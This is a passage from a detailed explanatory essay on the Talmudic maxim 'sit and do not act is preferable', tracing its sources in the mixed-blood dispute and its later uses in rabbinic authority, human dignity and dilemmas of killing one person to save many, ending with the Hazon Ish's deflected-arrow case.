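# Shev ve-al ta'aseh adif: the Talmudic preference for inaction

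## What does "sit and do not act" mean, and where does the Talmud say it?

*Shev ve-al ta'aseh adif*, "sit and do not act is preferable", is a maxim of halakha, the religious law of Judaism. Under this maxim, a person who will breach a command whether they act or refrain should refrain. The opposite course is called *kum va-aseh*, "stand and act". The rabbis of the Talmud also used the contrast to limit their own power to suspend commandments, and later authorities applied it to the question of killing one person to save others. The maxim's classic source is an argument about animal blood in the Jerusalem Temple.

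Halakha rests on the Torah, the five books of Moses. The Mishnah is a collection of rulings and disputes that rabbis in the land of Israel compiled around 200 CE. The Babylonian Talmud adds about three centuries of later discussion, much of it the work of anonymous editors. Readers cite the Talmud by tractate, leaf and side, so "Eruvin 100a" means the front of leaf 100 in the tractate Eruvin. The rabbis distinguished Torah law, which they held to come from the Torah itself, from rabbinic law, which they enacted on their own authority, often to keep people from breaking Torah law. In cases of doubt, one must be strict about Torah law but may be lenient about rabbinic law.

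Commandments come in two forms. A positive commandment is an order to do something, such as hearing the shofar, a ram's horn, on the New Year. A prohibition is an order not to do something, such as wearing wool and linen together. People usually breach positive commandments by doing nothing and prohibitions by acting, but there are exceptions. Working on the Sabbath is an act, yet it breaches the positive commandment to rest. Someone who watches a neighbour drown breaches a prohibition by doing nothing. The maxim distinguishes between breaching a commandment by acting and breaching it by doing nothing, whichever kind of commandment it is.

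### The mixed blood

While the Temple stood, a priest applied the blood of an offering to the altar, once for a firstborn animal and four times for a burnt offering. Yisrael Bankier's *Bal Tigra and Bal Tosif* explains that the four applications were, strictly, throws at two corners that together reached all four sides. Rabbi Eliezer and Rabbi Yehoshua, who taught around the end of the first century, disagreed about what the priest should do if the blood of the two animals mixed. Rabbi Eliezer required four applications of the mixture and Rabbi Yehoshua one (Zevachim 80a, Sefaria).

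Rabbi Eliezer first objects that a priest who applies the mixture once breaches "do not diminish", because the burnt offering gets one application instead of four. The phrase comes from Deuteronomy 13:1, where Moses tells the Israelites neither to add to the commandments nor to take away from them. Rabbi Yehoshua answers that a priest who applies the mixture four times breaches "do not add", from the same verse, because the firstborn gets four applications instead of one. Rabbi Eliezer replies that the ban on adding holds only for blood on its own, not for blood in a mixture. Rabbi Yehoshua responds that the same must then be true of the ban on diminishing.

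Each man's arguments so far could also be used by the other. Rabbi Yehoshua then makes one that Rabbi Eliezer cannot use. He says that if you apply the blood four times, you breach "do not add" with your own hand, whereas if you do not, you breach "do not diminish", but not with your own hand.

This last argument is a fallback, since Rabbi Yehoshua has just claimed that neither ban applies to a mixture. He now says that even if both do, one application is the better breach. Rabbi Eliezer may never have accepted that there was a dilemma. Obadiah of Bertinoro, a fifteenth-century commentator whom Bankier cites, explains that Rabbi Eliezer regarded the surplus blood as if it were water. Yom-Tov Lipmann Heller, in the seventeenth century, concluded that only Rabbi Yehoshua thought "do not add" was at stake. The Ritva, a medieval Spanish commentator, gives a reason why it might not be: a person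 adds to a commandment only by doing the extra thing as part of that commandment, and the priest makes the extra applications for the sake of the other animal.

The outcome matters little for the owners, because one application is enough, after the fact, to make both offerings valid, even though the burnt offering should ideally have had more. Commentators have wondered what Rabbi Yehoshua would have said if one application had left the burnt offering invalid. Samuel Eidels, a Polish Talmudist who died in 1631, thought Rabbi Yehoshua would then have agreed to four. Isaac of Karlin, in the nineteenth-century commentary *Keren Orah*, argued that Rabbi Yehoshua would more likely have declared both lots of blood unusable, since four applications would still violate the rule against adding.

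If Eidels is right, the preference for inaction gives way when refraining would cause a great enough loss, whereas on Isaac of Karlin's view it can hold even when both offerings go to waste. Bankier suggests a narrower explanation of Eidels, who may simply have accepted Rabbi Yehoshua's claim that a mixture suspends the ban on adding.

The phrase "sit and do not act is preferable" appears in the later discussion in Eruvin 100a, not in the exchange itself, where Rabbi Yehoshua only remarks on one case. *Eruvin 100*, a page from the women's Talmud study organisation Hadran, gives the text in Hebrew and English. The discussion cites the blood dispute as a precedent for a different problem, and sums up Rabbi Yehoshua as holding that sitting is preferable and Rabbi Eliezer as holding that standing and acting is preferable. On Heller's reading, the summary of Rabbi Eliezer's view is a little unfair,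 because he saw no breach in acting.

Rabbi Yehoshua's priest does not literally "sit" either, since he takes the blood to the altar and applies it once. Aryeh Leib Gunzberg, an eighteenth-century Talmudist, made this point in *Turei Even*. He argued that someone who does not perform a commandment at all does not "diminish" it, so a priest who applied no blood would break neither ban. A priest who applies it once diminishes the commandment through his own action, because he performs it incompletely.

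Meir Simcha of Dvinsk (1843–1926) answered him in *Ohr Sameach*. Once someone has slaughtered the animal, the priest owes at least the first application, and making it breaches nothing. The breach comes afterwards, when he stops, and stopping is passive. Meir Simcha compares a circumcision due on the Sabbath when the preparations for treating the wound have spilled. Nobody postpones the circumcision, although someone will then have to make new preparations on the Sabbath to protect the child's life. His reasoning is that people should do what is due now and deal with the next step when it comes. If this answer is right, "sit" means not taking the further step that would itself be a breach, rather than keeping still throughout.

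### The person in the tree

Eruvin brings in the blood dispute while discussing a person who is up a tree on the Sabbath and wants to get down. The rabbis banned climbing trees on the Sabbath for fear that the climber would pick something, which Torah law forbids. Yosef Zvi Rimon explains in *Kotzer (Part 2)* that the ban also covers any other use of a tree, including sitting in it. Climbing down and staying put are therefore both uses of the tree. Two teachings from the period of the Mishnah disagree about whether the climber may come down.

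The Talmud's discussion begins with ordinary ways of reconciling the two teachings. Perhaps the climber in the first teaching went up before the Sabbath began and the climber in the second went up after. Perhaps the first climbed unwittingly and the second on purpose. Or perhaps both climbed unwittingly, and the teachings differ over whether to penalise an innocent climber to deter deliberate ones.

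Then Rav Huna, son of Rav Yehoshua, a later Babylonian sage (his father is not the Rabbi Yehoshua of the blood dispute), proposed that the two teachings reflect the same disagreement as the one about the blood. The climber commits a breach by acting if they come down and by sitting if they stay up. Rabbi Eliezer, who prefers acting, would send the climber down, while Rabbi Yehoshua, who prefers sitting, would leave them where they are.

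Two suggested replies challenge the comparison. Rabbi Eliezer may favour acting only where the act fulfils a commandment, as the extra applications do for the burnt offering. Climbing down a tree fulfils no commandment, so he too might tell the climber to stay. Rabbi Yehoshua may favour inaction only where it is not itself a transgression. The person in the tree transgresses anew every moment they stay, so he might tell them to come down. If both replies are right, each rabbi would give the opposite of the ruling Rav Huna expected from him.

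The reply about Rabbi Yehoshua is hard to reconcile with the Mishnah, where he grants that the priest who stops at one application has breached "do not diminish". Presumably the difference is that the priest only leaves something undone, whereas the climber is doing what the rabbis banned by using the tree the whole time. If so, the maxim applies to omissions but not to a forbidden activity that involves no movement.

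Later law settled the tree case without the maxim. According to Rimon, the *Shulchan Arukh*, Joseph Karo's sixteenth-century code, allows a person to come down if they climbed before the Sabbath or by mistake, but forbids it if they climbed on purpose. The idea that staying up is itself a breach still survived. The *Eglei Tal*, a later work on Sabbath labour, requires an innocent climber to come down at once. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a twentieth-century authority in Jerusalem, thought that even a deliberate climber should come down if they could do so in a single jump, since a jump does not use the tree. The medieval authority Solomon ibn Adret reasoned, however, that an object left in a tree before the Sabbath is not "using" the tree, so nobody may fetch it down.

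### Where the rule stops

In *A Look at Leniency and Stringency and Halachic Ruling*, Michael Avraham, an Israeli rabbi who writes on the logic of halakha, draws a general rule from the case of the mixed blood. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, ruled with Rabbi Yehoshua that the blood gets one application. Avraham infers that when two norms of equal weight conflict and nothing else decides between them, one should refrain from acting, whether both are prohibitions or both are positive commandments.

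When a positive commandment collides with a prohibition, by contrast, the law favours acting. Deuteronomy 22:11 forbids wearing wool and linen together. The next verse commands fringes on the corners of a garment, and those fringes included a sky-blue thread of wool, so putting the full fringes on a linen garment would break the ban on mixing. In the passage that Hadran's *Yevamot 4* translates, the sages take the fact that the two verses are adjacent as proof that the positive commandment overrides the prohibition. Torah law therefore allows the woollen thread, whereas "sit and do not act" would mean leaving it off.

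A positive commandment overrides a prohibition only under certain conditions, several of which Hadran's *When do the ends justify the means?* (2026) collects. Reish Lakish, a third-century sage, limited the override to cases where a person cannot keep both commands. For example, nobody may use white wool threads on a linen garment if white linen threads will do. A positive commandment also does not override a prohibition that is backed by a second positive commandment. Nobody may do forbidden work on the New Year to get a shofar, because work on a festival breaches both a prohibition and the commandment to rest. Nachmanides, the thirteenth-century Spanish commentator, explained why the positive commandment takes precedence by tracing positive commandments to the love of God and prohibitions to the fear of God, and he held that love is the greater.

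Applying the blood is a positive commandment and "do not add" is a prohibition, so the commandment should override the prohibition, and Rabbi Eliezer should be right. A reader raised this objection with Avraham, whose answer appears online as *Eruvin 100*. Avraham takes it seriously because liquids mix completely, so every application contains both kinds of blood and the case does resemble an override.

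Avraham notes that the priest would fulfil the commandment with one animal's blood and breach the prohibition with the other's, whereas a single woollen thread both fulfils the commandment of fringes and breaches the ban on mixing. The priest's case looks more like fulfilling a commandment by means of a separate transgression, which is not an override. He offers this only as a first thought, and wonders whether the two sages disagreed about this very point.

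There are at least two other possible answers to this question. Rabbi Eliezer himself argued from "do not diminish", which is a prohibition. On those terms, the dispute sets one prohibition against another, with no positive commandment to override either. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian sage, said in a discussion of sacrificial food that a positive commandment does not override a prohibition in the Temple. If that rule covers the altar, the question does not arise.

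The preference for inaction does not apply when a life may be in danger. Sefaria's *The Imperative to Save Life* includes Rabbi Matya ben Ḥarash's ruling that a person with a pain in the throat may have medicine on the Sabbath, because the pain might be a sign of something fatal and even an uncertain danger to life overrides the Sabbath. In Hadran's translation, *Yoma 84*, the sages also object to hesitation. Whoever sees a child fall into the sea should spread a net and pull the child out, even though the net will also catch fish. Whoever sees a child locked behind a door should break it down, even if they also want its boards. They need no permission from a court, and those who act quickly deserve praise.

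If doctors prescribe eight days of treatment starting on a Sabbath, nobody may delay it until nightfall to avoid breaking a second Sabbath. The third-century sage Shmuel based this on Leviticus 18:5, where God tells the Israelites to live by the commandments, which Shmuel took to mean that they should not die by them.

Rescue is also a duty in its own right. Leviticus 19:16 reads "You shall not stand idly by the blood of another", and in Sanhedrin 73a, also translated on Sefaria, the sages apply the verse to anyone who sees a person drowning, being dragged off by a wild animal, or under attack by bandits. They ask why the verse is needed, since they already derive a duty to save lives from the law of returning lost property. They answer that the law of lost property would only require a bystander to help in person, while this verse also requires him to hire others. Doing nothing is itself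 the offence here, so a bystander could not use his inaction as a defence.

The remaining cases are those in which a person does not know which command applies to them, and avoiding a breach of one risks breaching the other. Ketubot 15b deals with an abandoned baby in a town where half the people are Jews and half are not. Avraham asks what such a child should do later in life about the Sabbath and the study of Torah. In Talmudic law a Jew must do both and a non-Jew may do neither, so the foundling might break a command either way. Avraham's solution is to sit and not act. Keeping the Sabbath consists of refraining from work, so the foundling keeps it. Studying is an act, so the foundling does not study. Avraham allows that someone could dispute the example on the ground that a Jew's duty to keep the Sabbath is stronger than a non-Jew's duty not to. The two sides would then be unequal, and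 the maxim would not apply.

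## When can inaction set aside a commandment, and what counts as inaction?

The foundling and the priest with the mixed blood must each choose between two breaches. A second Talmudic formula, *shev ve-al ta'aseh shani* ("sit and do not act is different"), concerns rabbinic authority. Under it, rabbis may tell people to leave a Torah commandment undone, but generally not to break one by acting.

### Rav Hisda's challenge to Rabba

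The argument behind the formula starts with *terumah*, the share of their crop that farmers owed the priests and that only priests and their households could eat. The Mishnah forbids setting aside impure produce as *terumah* for pure produce, and says that anyone who does so on purpose "has done nothing". Rav Hisda, a Babylonian sage of around 300 CE, took this literally and held that the share becomes ordinary produce again, because otherwise the owner might think he had met his obligation and never set aside a proper share.

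Rav Hisda's colleague Rabba objected to this view, in an exchange translated in Hadran's *Yevamot 89*. Torah law treats the impure share as valid, so on Rav Hisda's view the rabbis would be turning sacred food into ordinary food merely as a precaution. Rabba asked whether a court can "uproot" something in the Torah.

Rav Hisda thought so, and cited cases. In one, a woman remarries after hearing that her husband has died abroad, but he returns. The Mishnah declares her children by either man *mamzerim*, offspring of a forbidden union, who may not marry ordinary Jews. But Torah law regards her child by the first husband as an ordinary Jew, who may not marry a mamzer. By calling him a mamzer, the rabbis seem to permit that marriage. Rabba replied that the child may marry neither a mamzer nor an ordinary Jew, so the rabbis had added a ban without lifting one.

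In another case, an orphan girl's mother or brother marries her off while she is a minor. Only rabbinic law recognises the marriage, but the husband inherits from her in place of her father's family. He can inherit because courts have power over property, which the sages derived from Ezra 10:8, where the leaders threaten to confiscate the goods of anyone who ignores a summons.

In the decisive case, discussed in Hadran's *Yevamot 90*, a priest knowingly puts impure blood on the altar. Torah law accepts the offering, but the rabbis said it is not accepted. Rabbi Yosei bar Hanina explained that the owner has still atoned, and that the rabbis only stopped the priests from eating the meat. But eating the meat is a commandment, so the rabbis seem to have set that commandment aside. The reply is that "sit and do not act is different", because the priests breach the commandment by not eating.

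Rav Hisda then said that he had been about to raise seven more cases, and that this reply answered them all. He listed the cases in nine words. My Jewish Learning's *Yevamot 90* remarks that a reader must either know the whole Talmud or find a commentary to see what he meant.

| Case | What the rabbis banned | What goes undone |
|---|---|---|
| Convert circumcised on the eve of Passover | Eating the Passover lamb, since they treated him as impure | The Passover offering |
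| Sprinkling | Sprinkling purifying water when Passover eve is a Sabbath | The Passover offering, for someone impure from a corpse |
| Circumcision knife | Carrying the knife on the Sabbath, even over rooftops | Circumcision on its proper day |
| Linen cloak | Woollen fringes on linen | The commandment of fringes |
| Lambs for the festival of Shavuot | Applying their blood on the Sabbath after slaughter with the wrong intention | The rest of the offering |
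| Shofar | Blowing it on the Sabbath | The shofar on the New Year |
| Palm branch | Carrying it on the Sabbath | Taking it on the first day of the festival of Sukkot |

The rabbis forbade blowing the shofar when the New Year falls on a Sabbath because they feared that someone might carry it four cubits (about two metres) through a public place, which Torah law forbids on the Sabbath. People who obey the ban therefore breach the Torah's command to blow the shofar through inaction.

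Solomon ibn Adret holds that the silence does not breach "do not diminish", the ban that Rabbi Yehoshua's priest faced. Yaakov Medan (2022) cites him in *יש כח ביד חכמים לעקור דבר מן התורה*, a Hebrew lecture that a student wrote up. In ibn Adret's view, the bans on adding and diminishing apply to what a person does on their own initiative, or to an accident such as the mixing of the two animals' blood, but not to a court that sees a need, because Deuteronomy 17:11 tells people to follow the court's instruction.

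Aryeh Leib Gunzberg argued in *Turei Even* that the rabbis suspend a commandment only when keeping it might lead someone to break a Torah prohibition. YUTorah's *The Power of the Rabbis to Override Torah Law* (2012) notes that this is hard to reconcile with Tosafot, the glosses of medieval French and German scholars. Tosafot use the same power to explain why hired workers may shorten the grace after meals, where the rabbis' concern was the employer's time. One later answer is that only a universal suspension, not a local one, requires a prohibition to be at risk. Another is that the workers' case does involve a prohibition, because dawdling on an employer's time is a kind of theft.

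Menachem Elon, an Israeli judge and historian of Jewish law, counted "sit and do not act" among the principles of rabbinic legislation. *Re-examining progressive halakhah*, a collection edited by Walter Jacob and Moshe Zemer, summarises his view that a court may rule that people should not carry out a precept, such as blowing the shofar. The converse principle, which lets a court order people to do what the Torah forbids, is the most controversial of all. Rav Hisda accepted it and Rabba did not. The summary also classes the extension of the ban on meat and milk to poultry as "sit and do not act", but this fits badly because the decree adds a prohibition and leaves no commandment undone.

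### When a court may order an act

Rav Hisda's side cites further cases in which someone in authority seems to order an active breach. The sages explain each case on separate grounds.

Elijah offered a sacrifice on Mount Carmel, although Torah law then forbade sacrifices outside the Temple. Deuteronomy 18:15 commands people to listen to a prophet, and the sages understood this to include a prophet who tells them to break a commandment temporarily. Anyone who obeys is therefore keeping a positive commandment, which overrides the prohibition. The sages ask why courts should not have the same power as prophets, and answer that Elijah was protecting the Torah in an emergency by trying to stop idolatry.

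Courts also have emergency powers. Rabbi Elazar ben Yaakov had heard that a court may flog and punish beyond what Torah law allows, in order to protect Torah law. Under Greek rule, a court stoned a man for riding a horse on the Sabbath, which only rabbinic law forbids. Another court flogged a man for having intercourse with his wife in the open, under a fig tree. The tradition adds that neither man deserved his punishment, but "the hour required it".

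It is harder to say how long an emergency may last. Under an early rule, a wife who declared herself forbidden to her husband could leave with her marriage settlement. The rabbis later demanded proof, in case she was lying because she wanted another man. Ibn Adret explained the change as a court uprooting Torah law to protect public morals. Medan notes that ibn Adret's wording suggests a temporary measure, but the rule looks permanent. He prefers to say that the rabbis judged a wife's word not credible in these circumstances, and so uprooted no Torah law.

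The last ground is the annulment of marriages. A man sends his wife a bill of divorce by messenger, then cancels it before a court without telling her. Torah law allows this, but the rabbis had forbidden it because she might remarry, believing she was free. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel ruled that the cancellation has no effect. That seems to release a woman who is still married under Torah law. The Talmud answers that every man who betroths a woman does so subject to the rabbis' consent, so they can withdraw their consent and annul the betrothal.

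Ravina, a later sage, understood how annulment would work if the man had betrothed the woman with money, since a court can declare money ownerless. He asked how it would work if the man had betrothed her through intercourse. The answer was that the rabbis reclassified the intercourse as non-marital. In both cases the woman was never married, so the rabbis did not permit adultery. According to Medan, the Jerusalem Talmud, which was compiled in the land of Israel, has no concept of annulment and discusses the same divorce as a case of rabbis uprooting Torah law.

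Tosafot went further and held that rabbis may uproot Torah law even through an act whenever there is good reason. Their example is the rule that lets a woman remarry on the word of one witness to her husband's death, when Torah law requires two. If they are right, Rabba's limit is much weaker than it looks. Medan resists this too. He argues that a woman who remarries while her husband is still alive has to leave both men and loses her settlement, so she will check the story carefully. Her willingness to remarry is therefore strong evidence that her husband is dead.

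### The garment in the market and the unburied corpse

The formula also limits what people may do for the sake of human dignity. Sefaria's *Human Dignity In The Talmud* presents the discussion, which opens with the third-century sage Rav ruling that anyone who finds wool and linen mixed in their clothes must take the clothes off, even in the marketplace. Rav cites Proverbs 21:30, "There is neither wisdom, nor understanding, nor counsel against the Lord."

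The sages then look for cases in which human dignity overrides a prohibition. Mourners may follow a bereaved person across a field that might contain bones, and priests used to jump over coffins to greet a king. In both cases, only rabbinic law forbids the act. Another teaching seems to settle the matter: "Great is human dignity, as it overrides a prohibition in the Torah." Rav bar Shaba explained that this meant only the verse against deviating from what the judges say. The students laughed at him, because that verse is as much Torah law as any other. Rav Kahana told them to stop, explaining that the rabbis based all their own decrees on that verse and waived those decrees where dignity required it.

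An elder may also ignore a lost animal if leading it home would be beneath him, although Deuteronomy 22:3 forbids ignoring lost property. The sages found this exemption in the wording of the Torah, but they would not extend a rule about property to ritual prohibitions.

In the remaining case, a man is on his way to slaughter his Passover lamb or circumcise his son when he hears that a relative has died. He must carry on, because contact with the corpse would make him impure and other people can bury it. But if he comes across a corpse that nobody else will bury, he must bury it, even though he will then miss the commandment he set out to perform. The sages derived both rulings from a superfluous phrase in Numbers 6:7, which forbids a nazirite, a person under a vow of special holiness, to become impure even for his sister.

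The Talmud again answers that "sit and do not act is different", so the case does not show that dignity overrides Torah law in general. According to the translation in Hadran's *Berakhot 20*, burying the corpse does not itself break the commandment that the man misses. It makes him impure, and he then leaves the commandment undone. The loss may still be serious, since the Passover offering and circumcision are the two positive commandments whose neglect carries *karet*, a divine punishment of being cut off.

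Torah law normally forbids a priest or a nazirite to touch the dead, yet both must bury an abandoned corpse. To Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, this seemed to be an active breach for the sake of dignity. All Daf's *Insights Into The Daily Daf* reports his answer that the Torah never forbade them to become impure for a corpse of this kind, so they breach nothing.

Dignity can therefore excuse someone who leaves a commandment undone, but not the man in the market who is wearing wool and linen, even though he is standing still. His case suggests that passivity in this sense means more than not moving.

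### The linen garment

The linen cloak on Rav Hisda's list is the hardest case. The rabbis forbade woollen fringes on linen, although in Torah law the commandment of fringes overrides the ban on mixing wool and linen.

Sefaria's *Kessef Mishneh on Mishneh Torah, Fringes.3.7*, from Joseph Karo's commentary on Maimonides, records two reasons for the rabbis' restriction on fringes for linen garments. Rava feared that someone might mend a tear near the corner with linen thread and then use the loose ends as part of the fringes. Such fringes are invalid because they were not made for the purpose, so adding wool to them would break the ban on mixing wool and linen. Rabbi Zeira, who untied the fringes from his own linen garment, was concerned about clothes worn only at night. These need no fringes, so no commandment would excuse wool on a linen nightshirt. Rashi held that the rabbis banned only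 the blue woollen thread and still required fringes of white linen.

When the rabbis' decree leaves a garment without fringes, its owner still performs an act by putting it on. Tosafot asked how Rav Hisda could have called this sitting and not acting. *Parameters of Mitzvas Tzitzis*, a study sheet on the passage, gives their answer, which is that the commandment applies only to a garment someone is already wearing. The owner therefore puts the garment on before he is obligated, and takes no further action once the obligation begins.

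Tosafot themselves were uneasy about this, because the blessing over a fringed shawl thanks God for the command "to wrap oneself", which suggests that the commandment begins with the act of wrapping. A parallel set of glosses explains that the blessing refers to the state of being wrapped.

Gunzberg attacked the timing answer in his responsa, *Sha'agat Aryeh*. One objection is that a positive commandment overrides a prohibition only if a person fulfils the commandment at the same moment as they breach the prohibition. On Tosafot's account, someone who puts on linen with woollen fringes breaks the ban on mixing at once and fulfils the commandment of fringes only afterwards. The override should then fail, yet the Torah plainly allows it. According to a lecture on YUTorah, Elhanan Wasserman, a Lithuanian Talmudist who died in 1941, replied by distinguishing the act that a commandment requires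 from its fulfilment. Putting on the garment is the act, so it coincides with the breach even if the fulfilment comes later.

Gunzberg's other objection comes from the law of lashes. A court does not flog anyone for a passive breach. But if witnesses keep warning a man who is wearing wool and linen, he is liable to lashes for each warning he ignores, provided he had time to take the garment off and put it on again. He is liable even if he did not move. Putting the garment on must therefore make the whole period of wearing it active, and Gunzberg asks why the same should not hold for a garment without fringes.

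Gunzberg's own answer is that wool mixed with linen is forbidden to wear, while a garment without fringes is not, and its wearer has only failed to do something the Torah requires. He compares the wearer to a man who comes to the Temple on a festival without the offering he owes. Maimonides exempts that man from lashes because his breach is passive. Although the man walked in, his offense was failing to bring the offering.

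The *Mordechai*, a thirteenth-century German work, permits someone who cannot get valid fringes, or who cannot tie them because it is the Sabbath, to wear the garment without them. Its author asks whether anyone is forbidden to enter his own house because it lacks a mezuzah, the parchment that Jews fix to a doorpost. The *Mishnah Berurah*, a standard modern code, agrees, but does not let the wearer go outdoors on the Sabbath where carrying is forbidden. A discussion on Dafyomi.co.il suggests that if wearing a garment without fringes is a passive breach, dignity should allow someone to keep it on in public on weekdays.

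Gunzberg's test fits the cases better than Tosafot's, since it explains why a person must take off wool and linen in the market but may keep on a garment without fringes. In Tosafot's defence, the study sheet suggests that they counted any breach involving an act as active, and that the law of lashes has its own conditions. Gunzberg's own earlier case is also a problem for him. In *Turei Even* he held that the priest who applies the blood once diminishes the commandment through his own action, although that action is wrong because three applications are missing. He might reply that "do not diminish" forbids the incomplete performance itself, while nothing forbids wearing the garment.

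### Wasserman's two questions

In *Kovetz He'arot* and *Divrei Sofrim*, Wasserman asked why the rabbis can set aside a commandment only through inaction. One possibility is that they can cancel a commandment outright, but their power does not extend to active breaches, which are graver. The other is that an order to refrain cancels nothing. The Torah's command remains in force alongside the rabbis' order, and staying passive is the least offensive response to the conflict. Rav Hisda's words favour the second, since he concedes that sitting and not acting "is not considered uprooting".

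If the rabbis cancelled the commandment to wear fringes, someone who defies them by tying woollen fringes to a linen garment breaks Torah law, because nothing overrides the ban on combining wool and linen. If the commandment survives, the wearer has disobeyed only the rabbis. The same issue arises with the evening Shema, a passage that the Torah requires Jews to recite. The rabbis set a deadline of midnight to stop people putting it off. Jonah Gerondi, a thirteenth-century Spanish authority, held that nobody could recite it after that, whereas Aaron ha-Levi of Barcelona held that a late recitation counted until dawn.

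YUTorah connects Wasserman's question to the meaning of "passive". If the limit is on the rabbis' power, it should depend on the type of commandment, because they can cancel positive commandments but not prohibitions, which people generally regard as more severe. If the aim is to handle a conflict with the least offence, the limit should depend on whether the person acts. Ibn Adret took the first view in at least three places. On that view the linen garment poses no problem, because fringes are a positive commandment and it doesn't matter that dressing is an act. Tosafot's question arises only if the limit depends on the person's behaviour and the commandment still applies, so that it can be breached.

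The case of the lost animal gives ibn Adret some support. The elder who walks past it breaches a prohibition by doing nothing, yet the sages look for a verse to excuse him instead of pointing to his passivity. This is weak evidence, however, because they introduce the distinction between acting and refraining only later in the discussion.

Avraham's *Passive omission is preferable* summarises Wasserman's other question, which is why dignity excuses a passive breach of a commandment but not an active one. A passive breach may be less serious, so that dignity outweighs it but doesn't outweigh an active breach. Or the two kinds of breach may be equally serious and dignity evenly matched against both, so that the preference for inaction decides. On this second account, the rule applies the maxim of Eruvin 100a to a conflict between dignity and a commandment.

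The burial case is difficult for the second account. If the man stops to bury the corpse, he leaves his lamb unslaughtered, and if he goes on to the Temple, he leaves the corpse unburied. Each course involves an act and an omission, so a preference for inaction cannot choose between them. Either dignity outweighs the offering, or the verse alone decides the case. The market case is also difficult, because the man would be inactive if he kept his clothes on. If inaction simply broke ties, he could stay dressed, unless wearing wool and linen counts as a continuing act, as the law of lashes implies.

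## May one person be killed to save many?

A person may not stand by while a child drowns, but it is less clear what they should do when the rescue would kill someone else. Later rabbis disagree about whether the preference for inaction applies in that case, and whether it holds no matter how many people die as a result.

### Whose blood is redder?

In Sanhedrin 74a the sages rule that a person under threat of death should break any commandment except the bans on idolatry, murder and the gravest sexual offences, such as incest and adultery. They support the exception for idolatry with a verse but, according to the Steinsaltz Center's *Sanhedrin 74a-b* (2017), rely on reasoning alone for murder. A man told Rabba that the ruler of his town had ordered him to kill someone or die. Rabba told him to accept death, and asked who could say that his blood was redder than the other man's. Sefaria's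 *Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* translates the parallel passage in Pesachim 25b, where the sage is Rava.

Rabba's question puts the two lives on a par but does not explain why the man under threat should die rather than kill. Netanel Auerbach's Hebrew lesson *Killing for the Sake of Rescue* quotes an answer from the students of Jonah Gerondi, known as Rabbenu Yonah. They took "redder" to describe the person who would go on to fulfil more commandments, and nobody can know who that is. To explain why the man still may not kill to save himself, they applied the formula that the Talmud uses for rabbinic decrees, "sit and do not act is different", because people must avoid committing any sin with their own hands.

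Tosafot used the same reasoning to excuse a man whom bandits are about to throw onto a baby, which will crush it. If he can prevent this only by giving up his own life, Tosafot held that he need not do so, because he performs no act and can ask in turn how anyone knows that the baby's blood is redder than his.

Whether Tosafot are right depends on why a person must die rather than kill. Shlomo Dichovsky, an Israeli rabbinical judge, sets out two explanations. One is that the verse "live by them", which lets people break commandments in order to survive, does not apply when one life is set against another, so the ban on murder remains in force. The other is that the verse applies to both people, their claims cancel out, and the law defaults to sitting and not acting. Tosafot's exemption follows naturally from the second explanation.

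Hayyim Soloveitchik (1853–1918), a Lithuanian Talmudist, read Maimonides as holding that the ban remains in force and the man is therefore not exempt. In the passage that opens Sefaria's *Even Ha'azel on Mishneh Torah, Foundations of the Torah 5.1*, Maimonides requires a person to die rather than commit murder, and makes no exception for someone whose body the killers use as a weapon. On this reading, the man must resist even if he is killed for it. The only evidence for this reading is Maimonides' silence, since he never discusses the case of the baby.

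The two sides also differ over a case in Bava Metzia 62a, where two people are in a desert and one has only enough water for one person. Rabbi Akiva allows the owner to drink it all. Chaim Jachter reports in *Self Driving Cars* that the *Minhat Hinukh*, a nineteenth-century commentary, saw Tosafot's principle in this ruling, since the owner is passive and need not die for his companion. Soloveitchik thought Rabbi Akiva was only limiting the duty to rescue. The owner of the water kills nobody, so if Soloveitchik is right, the case has little bearing on a man who is about to crush a baby.

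### Handing over one of the group

Rabbi Eliezer and Rabbi Yehoshua, who disagreed about the mixed blood, also disagreed about a man carrying loaves of *terumah*. A gentile threatens to make all the loaves impure unless the man gives him one. Rabbi Eliezer says the man must let the gentile defile them all. Rabbi Yehoshua says he should put one on a rock in front of the gentile. Rabbi Yehoshua here favours a small act to limit the loss, so he did not prefer inaction in every case. But the Mishnah then rules, without recording a dispute, that if attackers threaten to rape a group of women unless they surrender one, the women may not hand anyone over.

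The Jerusalem Talmud applies the same rule to killing. If attackers threaten to kill a group of travellers unless they hand over one person to die, the travellers must refuse, even if all of them will be killed. They may comply if the attackers name the person they want, as in the case of Sheba son of Bichri, who rebelled against King David and took refuge in a walled town. The besieging general demanded Sheba by name, and the townspeople threw him Sheba's head. Reish Lakish allowed this only if the named person deserved death, as Sheba did, while Rabbi Yohanan allowed it even if he did not. Maimonides followed Reish Lakish.

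A story in the same passage suggests that even a permitted surrender was not admirable. The government was hunting Ulla bar Qoshav, who fled to Rabbi Yehoshua ben Levi in Lydda. Soldiers surrounded the city and threatened to destroy it, and the rabbi persuaded Ulla to let himself be handed over. The prophet Elijah then stopped visiting the rabbi. After the rabbi had fasted many times, Elijah returned and asked whether he should appear to informers. The rabbi protested that he had followed a recognised teaching, and Elijah asked whether it was a teaching for the pious.

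Ohr Somayach's *Sanhedrin 72* notes that Rabba's reasoning seems to favour handing someone over. If the group refuses, the person they protect dies anyway, so handing that person over does not prefer one life to another. Joseph Karo, in his commentary on Maimonides, answered that the ban on doing so does not depend on Rabba's reasoning. He held that the sages had a tradition that people must die rather than take part in murder, and that they gave the reasoning for the cases it fits. Another commentary, the *Lehem Mishneh*, suggests that the attackers might relent. Avraham, in *Dilemmas in Matters of Human Life*, objects that this avoids the hard case, in which everyone knows the attackers will not relent.

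### The Hazon Ish's arrow

Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz (1878–1953), known as the Hazon Ish after the title of his works, imagined a case in which no attackers make demands. Someone sees an arrow flying towards many people and can deflect it, but it will then kill one person who was in no danger.

The question apparently came from a road accident. A Hebrew note on the case by Ze'ev Frimer (2014) traces the story to a memorial volume for David Frankel, a regular visitor to the Hazon Ish's home. A driving instructor lost control of his car while coming down Mount Carmel, and it headed for a group of people. He swerved and killed one person instead. He asked a rabbi in Haifa whether he needed to repent, and the rabbi passed the question on.

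The Hazon Ish first argued for deflecting the arrow. He wrote that handing a person over to killers is a cruel act that doesn't save anyone by its nature, since the others survive only because of what the killers happen to want. Deflecting an arrow is essentially an act of rescue, and the one person dies only because he happens to be standing on the other side. Perhaps, then, people should minimize the loss of life. The Hazon Ish also mentioned Lulianus and Pappus, who won a high place in Paradise by giving up their lives to save the Jews of Lydda. However, they volunteered to die, unlike the person whom the deflected arrow would kill.

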